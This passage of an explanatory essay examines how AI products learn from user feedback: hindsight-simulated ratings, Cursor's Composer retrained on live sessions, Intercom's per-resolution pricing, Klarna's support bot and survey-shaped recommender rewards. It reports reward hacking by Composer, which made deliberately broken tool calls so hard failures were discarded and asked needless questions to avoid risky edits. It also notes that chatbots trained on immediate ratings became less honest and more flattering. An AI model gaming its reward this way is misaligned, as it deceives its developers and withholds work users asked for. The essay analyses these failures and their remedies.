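| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked for ratings only at the end of the chat would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. But people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback ended up worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing. Their first ratings were not significantly correlated with how much they benefited, while higher first ratings for the chatbot trained with hindsight went with greater benefit. Immediate ratings can indicate benefit when a chatbot is honest, but training a chatbot on them makes it less honest.

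The human test used only ten shopping scenarios, and participants chose from a few questions with prepared answers. The purchases were imaginary, so a bad choice had no consequences for them. The hindsight model also did better than the original on general tests, despite being trained only on shopping. Its average score for avoiding false statements on one test rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback lowered it to 0.43. This suggests some wider benefit, but it doesn't show that the method would prevent deception in very different situations.

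To use hindsight, a developer has to simulate what a user will do with the advice, what will result and how she will judge it. Product specifications provide most of the facts needed to simulate a purchase from a shop, and simulating a booking only requires knowing whether the reservation exists. There is no such record for someone deciding whether to leave her husband, and the consequences may take years to appear.

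How far into the future the simulation runs also matters. In Williams's advice setting, the transplant patient felt better right after skipping his medicine. A simulation that stopped that evening would still reward the chatbot for encouraging him. To avoid this, it would have to continue until his body rejected the organ. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences will require more elaborate simulations.

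A company could instead ask real users after the outcome is known, which would avoid the simulation's errors. But it would have to wait, as a university does when it judges a teacher by how her students do in later courses, and bad advice would harm some users in the meantime. This may be acceptable for small purchases that customers can return. For medical advice, the company would need a simulation that is accurate about rare, serious harms.

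## Coding agents and customer-service bots judged by what users do next

A company can sometimes learn how its help turned out from what users do next, without running simulations or asking for ratings. For example, a programmer probably found an AI agent's code useful if she kept it, and not if she deleted it. Nearly every user provides this kind of evidence, whereas users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only one message in a thousand. The evidence also tends to come later than a rating, after the user has had some time to find mistakes. But behaviour can mislead too, because people keep code they haven't read, and users came back more often to the flattering version of ChatGPT.

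### Retraining a coding agent every few hours

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, Composer, which reads files, runs commands and edits code at a programmer's request. Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding sessions. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the rewards in these sessions favour code that is correct and concise and follows good engineering practice. The simulation can reproduce the programmer's computer quite well, but not the programmer's behaviour, and real requests are often vague. In a benchmark Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, the median task description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks.

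Cursor therefore also trains Composer on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. A round takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day. Because the rounds are so short, users are reacting to the model being trained or a very recent version of it. With older data, training would be more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps.

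In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the user's code. Users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delays fell by 10.3 percent. Cursor gives no margins of error. The first two measures resemble what the training rewarded, so the test mainly shows that training improved what it rewarded. OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering update had the same weakness.

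### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw away training examples in which a tool call was invalid. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. An example with a broken call is discarded and has no effect on training, so it effectively scores 0. On a task with a 30 percent chance of success, a real attempt averages −0.4, so the agent does better by making a broken call. On a task with an 80 percent chance, an attempt averages 0.6, so the agent keeps trying. The broken calls therefore pile up on the hardest tasks, where they are easy to mistake for ordinary difficulty.

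Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1 like any other failure, an attempt with even a small chance of success is worth more than a broken call. The exploit resembles the altered phone numbers at Enterprise, although it arose without anyone having to plan it.

In the other, less obvious exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor didn't want to discourage questions altogether, because a question is often the right response to a vague request. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a correction the editing rate would have dropped steeply.

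Jackson and colleagues don't explain the quirk, but a reward that compares each edit with the average edit could cause it. Suppose Composer gets four kinds of task equally often, and users would keep its edits 90, 70, 50 and 30 percent of the time. The average is 60 percent, so training discourages edits on the two riskiest kinds, and Composer asks questions instead. The remaining edits average 80 percent, so the 70 percent edits are now below average too. Staff were monitoring how often Composer edited code, so they noticed the decline and changed the reward to stabilise the rate. They haven't published the new formula.

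After training on hearts, Meta's chatbot asked fewer follow-up questions, the opposite of what happened at Cursor. Neither company rewarded questions, but Cursor's agent could lose points by making an edit instead.

Needless questions can also raise Cursor's main measure, the share of edits that persist. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 60 are easy and users keep 90 percent of the edits, while 40 are risky and users keep half. Users then keep 74 of 100 edits. If Composer asks a question instead of making six of the risky edits, users keep 71 of 94. The share rises by about 2 percent, close to the gain Cursor reported, although users get three fewer edits they wanted. Cursor doesn't say whether the version in the A/B test asked needless questions. The drop in dissatisfied messages is some evidence that it didn't, because such questions would annoy people.

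### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, since every step from collecting the data to computing the reward can contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is also more likely to be noticed. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users have work to finish and react badly when it doesn't get done, so each exploit reveals a flaw in the training setup.

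This is right about cheating that users notice, but only if the reward takes their reaction into account, and in Cursor's own examples it didn't. A user whose request ended in a broken tool call was presumably unhappy, but Cursor had discarded the example. Staff found the excess questions by watching the editing rate, which they could also have done in a simulator. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes staff catching odd habits in simulated training, such as long passages of reasoning left in code comments, and adding rewards to correct them.

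Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model. That is true, but the difficulty is finding such a reward. A programmer may keep code with a security flaw for years because she doesn't know about the flaw. Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is long enough for a user to find out that a program crashes but not that it leaks passwords. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer and more informative as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge finished work.

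Real users still have a clear advantage over simulated ones because the developer doesn't have to guess in advance what will bother them. Programmers are also unusually good judges because they can run the code, whereas the simulated customers who received false booking confirmations had no way to check them. The argument for using real users is therefore stronger for coding than it would be for most services.

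People have to work with a faulty agent until somebody notices the problem. Frequent releases shorten the wait for a repair, but they can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose a fault becomes 10 percent more common with each version. After 32 versions, which Cursor could release in a week, it would be about 21 times as common, though no version would differ much from the one before. Comparing each new version with one from a month earlier would make this drift easier to see.

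### What counts as a resolved conversation

A simpler signal for customer-service bots is whether the customer asks for more help. Intercom, a customer-service software company, bases the price of its AI agent Fin largely on this signal. Under Intercom's *Fin pricing*, a business pays $0.99 for each conversation Fin resolves. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer replies with something like "that helped". It is "assumed" if the customer leaves after Fin's answer without asking for anything else, and 24 hours of silence counts as leaving.

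Customers who leave silently include people who got what they needed and people who gave up. Intercom's rules explicitly count a frustrated customer who leaves after an answer as an assumed resolution, which the business pays for. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person, and it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. But a customer who has lost patience with a chat window may well telephone instead.

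According to Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a customer who asks for a person still counts as resolved if the business has set Fin to collect information from her first and she stops replying. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes a much stricter rule for the same pricing, under which businesses pay only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. A manager who had read only Stripe's account would trust the resolution rate too much.

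The table uses invented numbers to show how the rate can rise without any improvement in the bot. In both columns, the same bot answers 1,000 customers, but in the second, the business has made the option to talk to a person harder to find.

| | Person easy to reach | Person hard to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solved, customer says thanks | 100 | 100 |
| Problem solved, customer leaves silently | 400 | 400 |
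| Problem not solved, customer leaves silently | 200 | 300 |
| Problem not solved, customer asks for more help | 300 | 200 |
| Resolution rate | 70% | 80% |
| Share of customers the bot helped | 50% | 50% |
| Charge at $0.99 per resolution | $693 | $792 |

The bot solves the same 500 problems either way. A hundred people who would have reached a human agent now get no help, and both the resolution rate and Intercom's income go up.

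The business may tolerate paying for failures because 99 cents for a customer who gives up is usually cheaper than a human agent's time, and it may not notice the damage until the customer shops elsewhere. CX Foundation (2026), writing about customer service generally, warns against overemphasizing "containment" and "deflection", which measure how well a company keeps customers away from its human agents. In its view, service suffers when raising these numbers becomes the strategy.

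Under its billing rules, Intercom earns 99 cents if Fin guesses at an answer and the customer stops replying, but nothing if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer stops replying. A bot trained to maximise billed resolutions would therefore learn to guess, whereas Composer learned to ask. The rules are not evidence that Intercom trains Fin this way, and its default of handing frustrated customers to a person costs it money.

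Paying per resolution still gives the vendor more reason to solve problems quickly than paying per message or per employee who uses the software does. Many customers who leave without replying also got what they needed. Someone who wanted to know whether her payment had arrived has no reason to write back once she knows. A business could estimate how many of its assumed resolutions are real by phoning a small random sample of these customers.

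A reward could also be based on how the conversation went. A customer who leaves after the bot has apologised three times in nearly the same words was probably not satisfied. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) analysed about 2,100 conversations with an AI assistant, each rated by the participant on a five-point satisfaction scale. They trained one model on measures of timing, repetition and changes of topic, without the words themselves. Given two conversations with different ratings, it picked the higher-rated one 68 percent of the time. A language model given the full transcripts was right 70 percent of the time, and a combination of the two was right 80 percent of the time.

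This could help a business find failures that don't show up in its resolution rate. Rewarding a bot for the same patterns would be riskier, since the bot could learn to vary its apologies without solving more problems. The method also depends on ratings, because Gooding and Grefenstette needed them to learn which patterns go with satisfaction.

### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, used both satisfaction scores and customers' behaviour to judge its customer-service bot. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot* quotes the results Klarna announced on 27 February 2024, a month after launching the assistant, which was built on OpenAI's technology. The assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, or two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied with it as with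 human agents. They made 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. OpenAI published the same figures as a success story.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when organising its customer service, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Fortune (2025) reported that Klarna was hiring freelance human agents, though it still wasn't replacing other employees who left. Klarna's AI assistant continued to handle two-thirds of inquiries, according to CX Dive, a trade publication.

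The problem hadn't shown up in the satisfaction score. In 2025 Klarna was still telling the newsletter Big Technology that the assistant's average score matched that of human agents. This doesn't necessarily contradict Siemiatkowski, because the assistant and the human agents may both have been mediocre. Klarna had outsourced the human agents' work to thousands of people, and one aim of its new hiring was to replace them as well.

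Klarna's assistant and its human agents also dealt with different problems. According to CX Dive, Siemiatkowski later said that AI could take over because customers often asked simple questions, such as whether they had paid. At first the assistant couldn't tell people why Klarna had turned them down for a service. Suppose human agents satisfy 90 percent of customers with simple questions and 70 percent of those with hard ones. If a bot takes over the simple questions and satisfies 70 percent of those customers, its score will match that of the human agents, who now handle only the hard questions. A manager would see no difference, although the human agents would have satisfied 90 percent of the bot's customers.

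The drop in repeat inquiries is better evidence that the assistant helped, since people with an unsolved payment problem usually have to come back. Some customers may still have given up, though, and the drop doesn't measure whether customers felt well treated.

Klarna has only partly reversed course, adding people for some conversations while giving AI more to do. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025), which also quoted an analyst at the research firm Forrester as saying the company had "overpivoted" on AI. By February 2026 Klarna had deleted its 2024 press release, and Siemiatkowski was saying that AI would not fully replace human customer service, according to CX Foundation. On 1 November 2026 IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026)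 still listed Klarna among the companies rehiring people after AI disappointed them. Sixteen days later Klarna gave a small group of users a new AI assistant for shopping, bookings and returns, as EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026) reports.

### Surveys as a correction for clicks

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, articles or products to show each user, have usually used behaviour as the reward from the start, learning from clicks and from how long people watch or read. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, argue that what people do can be very different from what they say they want. The researchers, all at Google, looked at more than two million survey ratings, from one to five, that users of a large commercial platform gave to items. People had typically finished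 more of the items they rated highly, but items finished to the same extent got quite different ratings. For example, someone may watch a video to the end and then feel misled by it.

The team added satisfaction to the reward. The platform already showed surveys to users at random, asking about an item from their recent history, but only about 2 percent responded. For every survey answer, there were thousands of clicks and other signs of engagement. The researchers therefore trained a model to predict whether a user would have rated an item four or five. Because most of the answers were favourable, the model could have been right most of the time by always predicting satisfaction. Counting each unfavourable answer three to five times worked best to prevent this.

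If p is the predicted chance that the user is satisfied, the reward for an item is roughly

engagement × p if p is above 0.75, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a user spends ten minutes on a misleading video, with p at 0.5, and four minutes on a useful one, with p at 0.9. The misleading video scores higher on engagement alone, by 10 to 4, and still scores higher after multiplying by p, by 5 to 3.6. With the cut-off, the misleading video scores 0 and the useful one scores 3.6. The cut-off also mattered in practice, since multiplication alone reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement.

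The researchers compared this reward with engagement alone in an A/B test lasting more than a month. Satisfied engagement rose by 0.23 percent and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93 percent. Both figures rely on satisfaction predicted by a separate model, because there were too few survey answers to measure it directly. Among the answers users did give, five-star ratings rose by 0.48 percent and one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.89 percent.

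Other reactions are a more independent check, since neither the reward nor the model behind it used them. Likes rose 0.53 percent, dislikes fell 1.11 percent, and users dismissed 3.03 percent fewer items. All these changes are small, but the team changed only one of several systems that propose items, and another system made the final choice.

Ratings worked as a remedy here partly because the recommender had few ways to game them. It chooses among items that already exist, so it can't compliment the user, say goodbye at the right moment or ask for five stars. It also doesn't control who gets a survey. And because the reward multiplies satisfaction by engagement, an item needs both to score well. Han and colleagues suggested a similar rule for hearts at Meta.

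Surveys correct only for faults that users notice. A viewer who enjoys a confident video full of false medical advice may watch it to the end and give it five stars. A reward that combines her behaviour with her rating would then score the video higher than many honest ones, because both are favourable.
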